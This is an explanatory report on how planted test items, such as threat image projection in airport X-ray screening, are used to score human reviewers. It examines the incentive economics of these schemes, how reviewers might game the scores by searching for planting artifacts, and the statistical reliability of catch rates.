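# Judging reviewers by the planted errors they catch: effects on what they look for and what they miss

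## How planted items are used to judge reviewers

A planted item is a known error or fake threat that an organisation puts into a reviewer's normal work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports plant images of weapons in the X-ray pictures that security staff inspect. Companies that pay people to label data can mix in questions with known answers, and software teams can test their code reviewers with deliberate bugs. Each reviewer's score, the catch rate, is the share of planted items that the reviewer flags. (Screening researchers call it the hit rate.) Employers and regulators use these scores to decide who needs more training, and sometimes to help decide certification or pay. These consequences give reviewers a reason to get good at catching planted items in particular, and it is an open question whether the scores then still reflect how well reviewers catch the real errors that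 cause harm.

### One screener, one bag

Airports plant test items using software called threat image projection (TIP). *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at one European airport. Screeners there rotate among four checkpoint positions, usually about every twenty minutes, and log in under their own user IDs when they take over the X-ray screen. While they inspect passengers' bags, the software sometimes inserts a stored X-ray image of a threat, such as a handgun, at a random position in the image of a bag. Nothing on the screen marks it as an insertion.

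If the screener suspects a weapon, she presses a button. She immediately sees a message that the threat was fake, and the system records a hit under her ID. She then has to inspect the bag again with the gun removed from the image, because the bag could still hold a real threat. If she lets the bag through without pressing the button, the system records a miss.

Screeners also learn when they miss a planted threat, at least in Europe. Under Regulation 2015/1998, the aviation security rules of the European Commission (2023), the software must show a message with the image after every planted threat, caught or missed, and keep the message up until the screener clears it. Until the message appears, the software must not give any hint that a fake threat is coming or has just appeared. The system must also keep each person's results for at least 12 months.

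Sometimes she presses the button when there is no planted threat. The software tells her so, and staff then search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. They may find a real knife or something harmless, such as a hairdryer. Her flag is a false alarm only if the item has nothing wrong with it. Most of the time there is no planted threat and she doesn't press the button, so the bag moves on and no message appears.

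Some systems instead show the screener a complete stored X-ray image of a bag with a threat already inside. A screener who can see the conveyor belt could notice that no such bag went in, so the Commission allows this method only where screeners cannot see bags entering the machine. It also wants the image library to be large enough that nobody is likely to see the same image twice in 12 months. Buser and colleagues point out that this method also lets an operator measure how often a screener raises a false alarm, by mixing in stored images of bags known to be harmless.

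### What the score reveals and what stays hidden

The table sets out what follows from each decision, depending on what the bag holds.

| What the bag holds | Screener flags it | Screener lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| A planted threat | Hit: instant message, stored result | Miss: instant message, stored result |
| A real threat | The search finds it | Miss: no message, no trace |
| Nothing wrong | False alarm: the search finds nothing | Correct pass: no message, no trace |

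In the right-hand column, neither a real bomb nor a harmless bag leaves any evidence when it gets through. A supervisor therefore learns from ordinary work what a screener found, but almost never what she missed. The top row is the only one where somebody knows the right answer in advance, so the supervisor can see a miss there.

An example with invented numbers shows the gap. Suppose the screener sees 1,000 bags and the software plants threats in 29 of them, which matches the 2.9% rate at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. She flags 23 of the 29, a catch rate of 79%. She also flags 40 of the other 971 bags, and searches find a real prohibited item in 3 of these and nothing in 37. The remaining 931 bags have no planted threat and no flag.

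Her employer would like to know her real detection, the share of unplanted errors that she finds. Here it equals 3/(3 + x), where x is the number of real threats among those 931 bags. If x is zero, she found every real threat, and if x is 3, she found half. Nobody can know x without opening all 931 bags, so the 79% has to serve as a stand-in for her real detection.

The catch rate counts only the 29 planted threats, so her 37 false alarms do not affect it. A colleague who flagged 200 bags out of caution might well score higher. Airports that insert threats into real passengers' bags generally judge screeners on this rate alone, without a matching one for false alarms.

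### Why airports plant threats

American officials worried about what screeners missed long before this software existed. *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes tests in 1978 in which Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agents carried potentially dangerous objects through checkpoints. Screeners failed to detect 13% of the objects that year and 20% in 1987. Results did not improve in the 1990s, and they got worse towards the end of the decade as testers made the objects more realistic and hid them more as a terrorist might. This matters for any scheme of this kind, because the score depended on how difficult the testers made the test. GAO's explanations for the misses included poor training, rapid turnover and the monotony of the job.

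Real bombs and guns are extremely rare in daily airport screening, and people are less likely to detect a target when it is rare. Psychologists call this the target prevalence effect, which Buser and colleagues trace to experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and others from 2005 onwards. It implies that a screener who does well on a test full of weapons may do worse at a checkpoint where almost every bag is harmless. Planting threats raises the number of targets. Airports typically insert them into 1% to 4% of bags, so targets are still rare but appear far more often than real weapons alone would.

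The other reason for planting threats is to give screeners feedback. A screener who overlooks a real weapon learns nothing from it, because nobody tells her and usually nobody knows. When she misses a planted threat, the system shows it to her while the image is still on the screen. Airports hope this keeps screeners motivated as well as alert.

Planting is also easier to do on a large scale than other kinds of test. The analysis by Buser and colleagues drew on nearly 1.2 million TIP events from 728 screeners over four years, but only about 1,200 covert tests, in which an undercover tester tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. A manager would find it hard to score every member of staff from covert tests alone.

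The FAA deployed TIP in late 1999 to keep screeners alert, train them on threats that are harder to spot, and measure their performance continuously. Officials shut it down right after the attacks of September 11, 2001, fearing that fake bombs on the screens would cause delays and panic. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created that November to take over screening, began bringing it back in 2003 with a much larger set of images.

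Only the third aim, measuring a screener's ability, needs an accurate score, and training orders and careers come to depend on that score. A planted gun can keep a screener awake even if nobody ever looks at her score, and it can teach her what a gun looks like even if the score is a poor guide to her ability. TSA's view of the first two aims has shifted. Its *Threat Image Projection*, a short public description archived in 2009, presented the system as a way to keep officers attentive, evaluate individuals and shape training programmes. In July 2017, after analysing several months of results, TSA told GAO that TIP worked well for vigilance but gave little help in designing or updating training, because the software inserts its threats at random. For training, TSA preferred intelligence on current threats, covert test results and separate image-interpretation sessions.

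### What a low score sets off in the United States

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) gives the fullest public account of the American rules as they stood that year. The official in charge of security at each airport had to check TIP results every month. Screeners who identified less than a target percentage of the planted threats in a month had to take remedial training, which instructors tailored to their weaknesses. TSA treats the target as sensitive security information and does not publish it.

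Failing a covert test had harsher consequences. By law, the screener had to stop the duty in question immediately and could resume it only after successful retraining. Screeners' jobs depended on a separate check, the annual proficiency review, which combines an X-ray image test with practical demonstrations such as pat-downs and bag searches, and takes place away from live checkpoints. Screeners who failed a part of it got remedial training and another attempt. After two failures, or in some cases three, they could lose their position.

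A low planted-item score could send an American screener back for training, but dismissal depended on a separate test that the screener knew she was taking. This was a fairly mild use of TIP, so the American record is not evidence of what happens when a screener's job depends directly on the catch rate.

The rule did not always operate as written. TSA required airports to upload their TIP results to a national database, yet nearly 14% of airports reported none in the 2013 fiscal year. This was partly because new X-ray machines had software that did not work with TIP, so staff switched TIP off for long periods, and partly because many older machines could not upload results automatically. Officials at all ten airports that GAO contacted said they used the scores to decide who needed training. But GAO concluded that, without complete data, TSA could not be sure that screeners everywhere were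 getting the retraining its policy required.

In October 2016, TSA issued a new directive and handbook on collecting the data and began following up with airports that sent none. By 2017 GAO was satisfied and closed its recommendation. GAO published no later follow-up, so the monthly rule is best read as US practice in 2016 and 2017, and TSA may have changed it since.

### What a low score sets off in Europe

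European rules leave more to each country. The Commission's Regulation 2015/1998, in its January 2023 version, requires every screener who operates X-ray equipment to be evaluated at the end of each six-month period. The employer or authority must give the results to the screener and use them to find weaknesses and adapt later training. They may also consider the results when the screener is due for recertification, which is required at least every three years.

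Buser and colleagues, citing earlier work by Bassetti, report that the European Union prescribes additional training for screeners whose TIP performance falls below a threshold. But the regulation's published chapters on training and equipment contain no such threshold, and they do not require the six-monthly evaluation to be based on TIP results. The Commission has put further detailed requirements for TIP in a separate decision, C(2015) 8005. The published rules require training in response to weak performance and allow that performance to count towards certification.

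On-the-job TIP can also replace the minimum six hours of image training and testing that screeners must normally complete every six months. It can do so if the library holds at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of working time on the equipment. An airport that does this may be using the same planted threats both to train its screeners and to grade them.

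The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) changed the rules on recertification from 1 January 2026. Previously, recertification for X-ray operators had to include a standardised image test and an evaluation of their performance in actual work. Now they must pass a theory test or interview as well as the image test, and national authorities may choose a practical test instead of the evaluation of actual work. Anyone who does not complete recertification within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, loses the entitlement to do the work.

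The new rules also require the national authority, or someone acting on its behalf, to carry out every part of recertification except the evaluation of operational performance. Employers may run that evaluation themselves, and it is the natural place to use TIP results. An employer that needs to keep screeners on the rota has an interest in the outcome.

The 2025 changes did not alter the six-monthly evaluation or its link to training. A further amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), mainly covers other matters, including access control, airport supplies and explosive detection dogs.

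Britain also regulates TIP for cabin baggage, and an outside contractor, QinetiQ, helps run it. According to QinetiQ's undated company description, *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company creates the threat items, reviews the resulting image libraries for quality, and sends a monthly summary of airports' results to the Civil Aviation Authority and the Department for Transport.

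Individual airports can go further than any of these governments. Buser and colleagues note that some reward or penalise screeners based on their TIP catch rate.

### Planted items outside the X-ray screen

Covert tests apply the same idea with real objects, and they test the whole checkpoint, including the search that should follow a flag. In the programme that GAO examined, TSA ran roughly 6,500 tests a year across nearly 440 airports, or about fifteen per airport, though in 2015 TSA judged its earlier results unreliable. In paid data labelling, the planted item is a gold question, a task with a known answer hidden among a worker's ordinary tasks. It can be a genuine task that an expert has already answered, so nobody has to fake anything. For code review, however, somebody has to invent a bug and put it where a real mistake might plausibly be. The same is true of errors planted in AI-written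 work to test the people who check it.

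## Why a reviewer might search for planted items instead of real errors

### The case for paying on planted items

A baggage screener who clears every bag is right almost every time, because almost every bag is harmless. Her employer cannot correct this with ordinary pay. If she earns a bonus for each bag she flags, or for each bag she clears, she can collect it on every bag without looking. A flat wage gives her no reason to lie about what she saw, but it also gives her no financial reason to look.

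The economist David Rahman designed a contract for this situation in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). A draft with the same title (Rahman, 2010) illustrates it with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night and report any mismatch. She is too busy to check his work, so she sometimes secretly takes money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which nights those are, so he has to count the money to find out which report will earn his wage.

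The payments depend on how often the owner plants a violation. Call that share p, and let the effort of looking cost the monitor 1. In the version Rahman works through, the owner pays 1/p when the monitor correctly reports a planted violation and 1/(1−p) when he correctly reports that all is well. A monitor who looks is always right, so he expects p × 1/p + (1−p) × 1/(1−p) = 2, or 1 after the cost of his effort. A monitor who always gives the same report without looking also expects 1, so slightly higher payments make looking the better choice.

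At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, where 2.9% of bags contained a planted threat, the payment for catching one would be about 34 times the cost of inspecting a bag. This is affordable when an inspection takes a few seconds. At the same rate, a code reviewer who needs an hour to read each change would have to earn most of a week's pay for each planted bug caught. The payment also grows without limit as planted items become rarer, and Rahman acknowledges that real budgets may not allow this.

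Contracts of this kind are common. Rahman points to covert tests of airport screeners, mystery shoppers in retail, and gold questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Anyone who wants to abolish a planted-item score therefore has to explain what else would give reviewers a reason to look for errors.

### What the contract requires of a planted item

The money that Ann takes is really missing, so any method Bob uses that detects her theft would also detect the same theft by a waiter. Some police forces tested their officers in a similar way. They dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen patrols and checked whether the full amount reached the property clerk. The wallet and the cash were real, so an officer who handed in every such wallet would presumably also hand in one that someone had lost.

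Because a planted X-ray image or an invented bug is an imitation, it may have an artifact, a feature that real errors lack and that shows someone planted it. For example, a gun pasted into an X-ray image might have an unnaturally sharp edge. The reviewer can then earn her pay by looking for the artifact.

In Rahman's formal model, the monitor, Robinson, watches a worker called Friday, and the owner sometimes secretly tells Friday to shirk. The owner loses Friday's output when he shirks, so Rahman suggests having him do something that doesn't reduce output instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. This works if Robinson has only one way of looking, which reveals the socks and the work together. But a real monitor could check the socks and ignore the work.

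Rahman also proves that a monitor's shortcut is harmless if it produces the same reports as proper monitoring whatever the workers do, since it still catches their offences. Searching for artifacts does not meet this condition, because it can produce the same reports as careful inspection when the gun is planted but different reports when the gun is real. To expose this shortcut, the employer has to plant something closer to a real gun, as in a covert test.

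If a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, and Bob honestly reports the mismatch, the contract doesn't pay Bob. Rahman can accept this because the contract is supposed to deter workers from any violation the owner didn't order. Review work also differs from the restaurant in this respect, because real errors in code and real knives in luggage keep turning up without anyone planting them. A workable scheme must therefore check flags on unplanted items and give credit for the correct ones. Airports already search flagged bags, but a software team would need someone to spend time checking every disputed comment.

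The contract also fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) examines a more general form of this problem, in which monitors watch other monitors and any two neighbours in the chain can make a corrupt deal to avoid a punishment. No such chain can work if the monitors have no ethical motives and rewards and punishments are limited in size. Similarly, if a supervisor looks good when her team scores well, she and her screeners would both gain if she quietly warned them. Most supervisors have some ethical motives, so this result describes a worst case.

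### Paying for one task out of several

Rahman's monitor chooses only whether to look, but a real reviewer also chooses what to look for, and pay affects that choice. The standard treatment, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), studies jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks and not others. Its main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Tests can cover basic skills but measure curiosity and creative thinking poorly, and critics feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out.

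Suppose the worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure with some error, and task 2, which it cannot measure at all. As long as the worker puts some effort into both, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes the other more burdensome. The denominator reduces the bonus when the worker dislikes risk (r) or the measure is noisy (σ²). The numerator, which matters more here, is the value of the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus would displace.

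Here, task 1 is catching planted items and task 2 is catching real errors. Catching a planted item, such as a fake gun, protects nobody, so B₁ is zero. If the two tasks compete for the reviewer's attention, C₁₂ is positive and the formula gives a negative bonus. If effort on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the formula gives a positive bonus, justified entirely by the real errors the reviewer also catches. The case for paying reviewers to catch planted items therefore depends on how much the two kinds of search overlap. If they are the same activity, there is only one task, and the catch rate is a noisy measure of it.

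Holmstrom and Milgrom also show when an employer should pay no bonus. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. If the job is worthless without care, and the builder can move attention freely between finishing on time and being careful, any bonus for punctuality draws all the attention away from care. A fixed wage works better, because the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind dividing it as the homeowner asks.

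That last assumption matters a great deal for review. Rahman's monitor makes no effort to look unless paid for it, whereas the builder takes some pleasure in working. If screeners on a flat wage would inspect bags reasonably well, an employer gains little by paying them for their catch rate and risks distorting their search. If they would let their minds wander, a distorted search may still be better than none. The target prevalence effect suggests that wanting to do well is not enough when threats are rare, but an employer can counter it by planting items without tying pay to them.

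Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure to different people. This is impossible in reviewing. In baggage screening, for example, nobody can assign the planted bags to one screener and the real ones to another without revealing which are which.

### Distorted measures and Goodhart's law

The economist George Baker, whose related work Holmstrom and Milgrom mention, studied how an imperfect measure leads a worker to put effort in the wrong places. His central point was that a measure can track performance well overall and still be a bad basis for pay, because the extra effort that raises the measure may not raise the thing the employer values. Suppose an airport finds, before tying pay to catch rates, that screeners with high catch rates also do well in covert tests. That is good evidence that careful screeners have high catch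 rates, but it does not show how a screener would try to raise hers by another ten points if her bonus depended on it.

Goodhart's law is the popular name for this kind of failure. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four variants of the law, and a planted-item score is open to all of them:

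| Variant | How it affects a planted-item score |
|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scorers are partly lucky, so their real detection is lower than their scores suggest. |
| Extremal | Score and detection rise together over the usual range but come apart at very high scores. |
| Causal | Careful search raises both score and detection, so raising the score by another route leaves detection unchanged. |
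| Adversarial | Reviewers who know how the score works use that knowledge for their own ends. |

An employer can reduce the effect of luck on each score by planting more items. But this doesn't stop a reviewer from looking for artifacts she has learned to recognise, and it gives her more practice at recognising them.

### A small model of cue search

This simple model, which does not come from the literature, illustrates how tempting the shortcut is. A reviewer can search in two ways. Careful search finds a share *a* of all errors, planted or real. Cue search looks only for artifacts of planting. A share *q* of the planted items have one, and cue search finds a share *c* of those. Real errors have none, so cue search never finds them.

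Careful search catches a share a of the planted items and misses 1 − a. Of those it misses, a share q have an artifact, and cue search picks up a share c of these. This gives

catch rate = a + qc(1 − a)

real detection = a.

Take a reviewer who does no cue search yet, so that c = 0. If she raises a by one percentage point, her catch rate rises by one point. If she raises c by one point, it rises by only q(1 − a) points. A reviewer who cares only about her score will therefore put her next bit of effort into cue search only if

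cost of one more point of c / cost of one more point of a < q(1 − a).

Suppose careful search finds 60% of errors, so a = 0.6. If 17% of planted items have an artifact, the bound is 0.17 × 0.4, or about 0.07, so cue search is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 7% of the effort of careful search. If 80% of planted items have an artifact, the bound is 0.32, and cue search is worthwhile whenever it takes less than about a third of the effort.

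Even the lower bound may give little protection against the shortcut. Careful search usually gets harder as a reviewer improves, because she finds the easy errors first. If one more point of careful search takes her an extra ten seconds per bag, and one more point of cue search takes half a second, the ratio of cue-search time to careful-search time is 0.05, and the shortcut is worth taking even at q = 0.17.

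The bound also depends on the reviewer's skill. With q = 0.8, it is 0.56 for a reviewer whose careful search finds 30% of errors and 0.08 for one who finds 90%. Weak reviewers have the most to gain from cue search and are also the ones at risk of falling below a minimum score.

Once a reviewer begins cue search, careful search becomes less rewarding, because some of the planted items it would find would have been caught anyway. The reviewer therefore has a stronger reason to continue with cue search. The bound for any value of c is q(1 − a)/(1 − qc). For a = 0.6 and q = 0.8, it rises from 0.32 at c = 0 to 0.53 at c = 0.5.

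The next table shows the catch rates of reviewers who find every artifact there is to find (c = 1).

| Real detection | Catch rate without cue search | Catch rate with cue search, q = 0.17 | Catch rate with cue search, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 17% | 80% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 67% | 92% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% | 96% |

A few artifacts make the scores somewhat too high, but the scores still separate good reviewers from bad ones. With many artifacts, a reviewer who never finds a real error scores 80%, and the scores of reviewers who find 40% and 80% of real errors differ by only eight points. An employer with a pass mark of 70% would then pass all four reviewers.

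The model leaves out several things that could change the result in either direction. It uses the same value of *a* for planted and real errors, although planted ones may be easier or harder to find. It also leaves out false alarms, so flagging carries no penalty. It assumes the reviewer cares only about her score, when many reviewers want to catch real errors and would find it strange to search for cues instead. On the other hand, a reviewer can come to rely on cues without intending to cheat. For example, a screener who sees a message after each planted gun may start to notice sharp edges without deciding to.

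Learning is the most serious omission. Practice on planted items can raise a, which benefits everyone, or it can make cue search easier. In the economist Michael Gibbs's analysis of on-the-job learning and incentive pay, faster learning tends to reduce the distortion in a performance measure, but it can make an employee better able to manipulate the measure when learning varies greatly between tasks. Learning varies about as much as it could in airport screening, because screeners hardly ever find out about a miss unless the threat was planted.

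### Whether to announce what is tested

What an employer tells reviewers in advance can also influence what they look for. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compared high-stakes school tests with police patrols meant to deter speeding, where the police must decide whether to announce their locations.

Suppose, for example, that the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and they fine a driver $100 for each mile on which they catch her speeding. If they keep their positions secret, the expected fine for speeding is $10 a mile. A driver who values speeding at $5 a mile slows down everywhere, while one who values it at $20 a mile speeds everywhere. If the police announce their positions, both drivers slow down for those 10 miles and speed on the other 90. The announcement therefore gains 10 miles of safe driving from the second driver and loses 90 from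 the first.

Lazear concludes that a school should announce the exact requirements of a test to pupils who find learning hard, because a weak incentive spread over the whole syllabus would lead them to learn nothing. A vaguer standard works better for more able pupils. An airport applying the same policy would tell struggling screeners that this month's planted threats will be knives and dismantled pistols, and would tell strong screeners nothing.

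Lazear's argument carries over to screening only if what screeners learn for the test also helps them find real threats. Learning to recognise dismantled pistols helps with real bags, but learning what a badly pasted image looks like does not. His reasoning therefore supports announcing categories of threat, but not revealing which bags contain them or how the software inserts them. Even announcing categories carries a risk that schools don't face, because a smuggler who hears that screeners are concentrating on knives can bring something else.

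The case for announcing which kinds of error will be tested is strongest when tests are scarce. Airport software can draw on thousands of stored images at little extra cost, so it can test for many kinds of threat at once, and an employer has less need to focus on a few. Planted bugs take skilled people time to write, so a software team with only a few may have to choose between testing one kind of error thoroughly and testing every kind lightly.

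The employer could instead concentrate planted items in randomly chosen weeks. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that irregular bursts of heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime. Bursts of testing fit a goal of deterring idleness better than a goal of finding errors every day, because reviewers can relax once they notice a burst is over.

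### Keeping the scoring rule vague

An employer might also announce what it tests but not how much each part will count. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates who could not predict the questions would have to prepare every part of the subject. More recently, the British researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood proposed more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals, after managers had learned to game a published list of performance indicators.

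Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when opaque incentives help. A worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure both. The worker finds one of them easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer wants a balance, because each task is worth more when the worker also does the other. Under any published linear pay rule, or menu of such rules, at least one type of worker will neglect the task they find harder. A rule generous enough to get one type to do its harder task is even more attractive to the other type, who finds that task easy and would do nothing else.

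In a model by Ederer and colleagues, the employer tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks earns the higher bonus rate, after the worker has chosen how to divide her effort between them. Her pay is either α + βx₁ + kβx₂ or α + βx₂ + kβx₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the results on the two tasks, β is the higher rate, and k, which is below 1, reduces the rate for the other task. A worker who dislikes risk protects herself by doing some of both. But she now bears more risk, and the employer has to pay her more to accept it.

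A published rule is better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to hedge, or if the employer has little need for balance. The coin toss is better when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other. It is also better when the worker is very risk-averse and the measures contain little noise, or when the errors in the two measures are closely correlated.

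Suppose a software team plants both security flaws and calculation errors, and each reviewer finds one kind easier to catch, but the team doesn't know which. Tossing a coin at the end of the quarter to decide which kind counts more could get reviewers to look for both. But it wouldn't discourage cue search, where reviewers look for signs that a bug was planted. If both kinds of planted bug share the same sign, a reviewer who looks for it scores well whichever way the coin lands. Because cue search protects reviewers from the uncertainty the coin toss adds, the toss might make it more attractive.

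Vagueness about what will be rewarded can shift effort only between things the employer measures. To shift it from planted items towards real errors, the employer needs a second measure that artifacts do not affect, such as covert tests with real objects, and must leave reviewers unsure which of the two will count. Covert tests would be a noisy measure of individual performance because, at the rate TSA ran them, a screener might face one in a year or none. A bonus based on the result would depend largely on chance, whereas Ederer and colleagues found that vague incentives outperform clear ones when noise is low. Pooling results across a checkpoint team would reduce the noise, but each screener would then have less influence over her own reward.

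TSA keeps its monthly target secret, which is a different kind of vagueness. A screener who doesn't know the pass mark may try harder to be sure of passing, but she still knows that her score depends on planted threats.

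## How accurately a planted-item score measures one reviewer

Two equally skilled screeners will rarely have the same catch rate in a given month. One may get a large pistol lying flat in a half-empty bag, while the other gets a thin knife edge-on behind a laptop. Before using scores to retrain, reward or discipline people, an employer should find out how much of the difference between scores is luck. It also needs evidence that the rest is related to catching real errors.

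### Reliability and validity

Psychologists often analyse test scores with classical test theory, which treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error e:

X = T + e.

For a screener, T is the catch rate she would have over an endless supply of planted items, and e is the luck in the items she happened to get. The theory assumes that luck averages out to zero and is unrelated to T. The variance of scores across a workforce, V(X), is then V(T) + V(e). Reliability is the share of this variance that comes from true scores:

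reliability = V(T) / (V(T) + V(e)).

At a reliability of 0.8, four-fifths of the variance in scores reflects lasting differences between screeners and one-fifth is chance.

Reliability describes how well a score separates people from one another. To see how far one person's score might be off, an employer needs the standard error, S√(1 − r), where S is the standard deviation of scores across the workforce and r is the reliability. If S is 7 percentage points and r is 0.7, the standard error is 3.8 points, so a screener who scores 80% probably has a true catch rate between 72% and 88%.

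A highly reliable score can still be useless. An airport could measure its screeners' heights with a reliability close to 1, and it would learn nothing about who finds bombs. Validity is the extent to which a score reflects what it is supposed to measure, which here is real detection, D. One way to express it is as a correlation:

validity = cov(X, D) / (σ(X) × σ(D)).

Under classical test theory, the correlation between reviewers' catch rates on planted items and their detection of real threats cannot exceed the square root of the catch rate's reliability. If the reliability is 0.5, the correlation can be at most 0.71. An employer can calculate reliability from planted items alone, but needs outside evidence about real threats to establish validity.

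### How many planted items a score needs

Planting more items reduces the effect of luck. If an employer judges people on k times as many items, the error variance of the average falls to V(e)/k, while the variance of true scores stays the same. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the new reliability r₂ from the old one, r₁:

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁).

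If 40 planted items give a reliability of 0.5, the formula predicts 0.67 for 80 items, 0.8 for 160 and 0.9 for 360. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore takes 200 more items, which is more than the 160 needed to reach 0.8.

Buser and colleagues checked this formula on their 1.2 million TIP events from the European airport, which cover July 2015 to June 2019, and found that it closely matched the reliabilities they observed for different numbers of events. The check was needed because psychologists developed the formula for tests with fixed questions, whereas TIP puts each threat into a different passenger's bag at a random position, and a screener's skill may change during the months it takes to collect the results. To measure reliability, they sorted each screener's events by date, paired neighbouring events, and randomly split each pair between two groups. They then correlated the screeners'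 catch rates in one group with those in the other, and averaged the result over 10,000 random splits.

They could then calculate how many planted items each screener would need to see in six months, the period over which airports and authorities often compile these scores. The figures in brackets are the share of screeners who saw fewer than they needed.

| Half-year | Reliability of 0.7 | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.9 |
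|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 (16%) | 159 (25%) | 357 (52%) |
| Fifth | 112 (16%) | 191 (21%) | 429 (50%) |
| Eighth | 189 (53%) | 324 (82%) | 728 (100%) |

Which column matters depends on how the employer will use the score. According to the testing literature that Buser and colleagues cite, 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, such as two teams trying out different equipment. A score with consequences for an individual, including compulsory retraining, should reach at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. In the last half-year, four out of five screeners at this airport had seen too few planted items to reach even 0.8, and nobody had seen enough for 0.9.

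The paper's main advice is that about 100 events are enough, but this applies to a reliability of 0.7 and to periods when the average catch rate was below 90%. It does not justify disciplining someone after 100 planted items.

Monthly scores are much less reliable. The average screener at this airport saw 345 planted items in a half-year, or about 58 a month. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 58 items would give a reliability of about 0.6 under the conditions of the first half-year and 0.4 under those of the eighth. According to GAO, the American rules had airports send screeners to remedial training based on monthly results, and Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, still describe a monthly standard, citing GAO. TSA's reliability figures are not public, and American screeners may see more planted items than European ones. But a monthly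 score would need several times as many items as at this airport to justify a decision about one person.

An employer who has to act on a small sample can at least correct for it. The usual estimate of someone's true score is

average score + reliability × (her score − average score).

Suppose screeners catch 85% of planted items on average, and one screener catches 70% in a month. If the score's reliability is 0.4, the best estimate of her true catch rate is 79%. If it is 0.9, the estimate is 71.5%. The same low score is therefore stronger evidence of weakness when reliability is high.

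### Why the scores became less reliable

The number of items needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled over the four years, even though luck affected each score less by the end. More items were needed because the screeners' true scores had moved closer together. The average catch rate had risen from below 90% towards the maximum of 100%, which left little room for scores to differ (a ceiling effect).

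Suppose two screeners with true catch rates of 80% and 90% each inspect 100 planted items. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is five points, half the ten-point gap between their true rates, so the better screener will nearly always score higher. If their true rates rise to 94% and 97%, the gap and the standard deviation are both about three points, and the weaker screener will often tie with the better one or beat her.

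Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the ceiling effect meant that everybody had learned to find threats. Experience, training and the selection of better staff may all have improved the screeners' skill, but the screeners may also have become familiar with the images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 threat images each and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Each threat item appeared in four images, taken from different angles. A screener who saw 345 planted images every half-year would have seen about 2,760 over the four years, so she would have seen many of the same guns and bombs several times. If she recognised them, or recognised artifacts in the planted images, her score would rise without her getting better at finding unfamiliar weapons.

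The data contained only hits and misses on planted images, which isn't enough to separate these explanations because they all predict more hits. An airport could learn more by comparing catch rates on newly added images with those on old images of similar difficulty. If screeners do much better on the old ones, familiarity is inflating their scores.

Buser and colleagues recommend that airports watch the average catch rate and, when it approaches 90%, replace more images, starting with those that nearly everyone catches. This restores the differences between screeners' scores, but it also lowers all of them, so an airport with a fixed pass mark would send more people to retraining even though none of them had got worse at the job. An employer who replaces images therefore has to reconsider the pass mark too.

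### Cabin bags and hold bags

Buser and colleagues found only one earlier study of TIP's reliability, Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005). It compared screeners' catch rates on odd-numbered and even-numbered days. Among 333 screeners of cabin baggage, the correlation was 0.19 for one month of data and only 0.33 for seven months. Correlations between successive periods of one to three months were somewhat higher, but none exceeded 0.58.

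These correlations understate reliability because each compares scores based on only half of the data. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 raises the seven-month figure from 0.33 to about 0.5, which is still too low for judging individuals. The formula also fits these results less well than those of Buser and colleagues. It predicts that extending the data from one month to seven would raise a correlation of 0.19 to about 0.62, almost double the 0.33 that Hofer and Schwaninger observed. An employer should therefore test the formula on its own scores before using it to decide how many items to plant.

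Scores were much more reliable for hold baggage. Among 74 screeners who inspected it, the odd–even correlation was 0.70 for one month of data and 0.94 for sixteen months. Correlations between successive periods were lower, at 0.60 for two successive months and 0.75 for two successive eight-month periods, perhaps because the screeners' skills changed over time.

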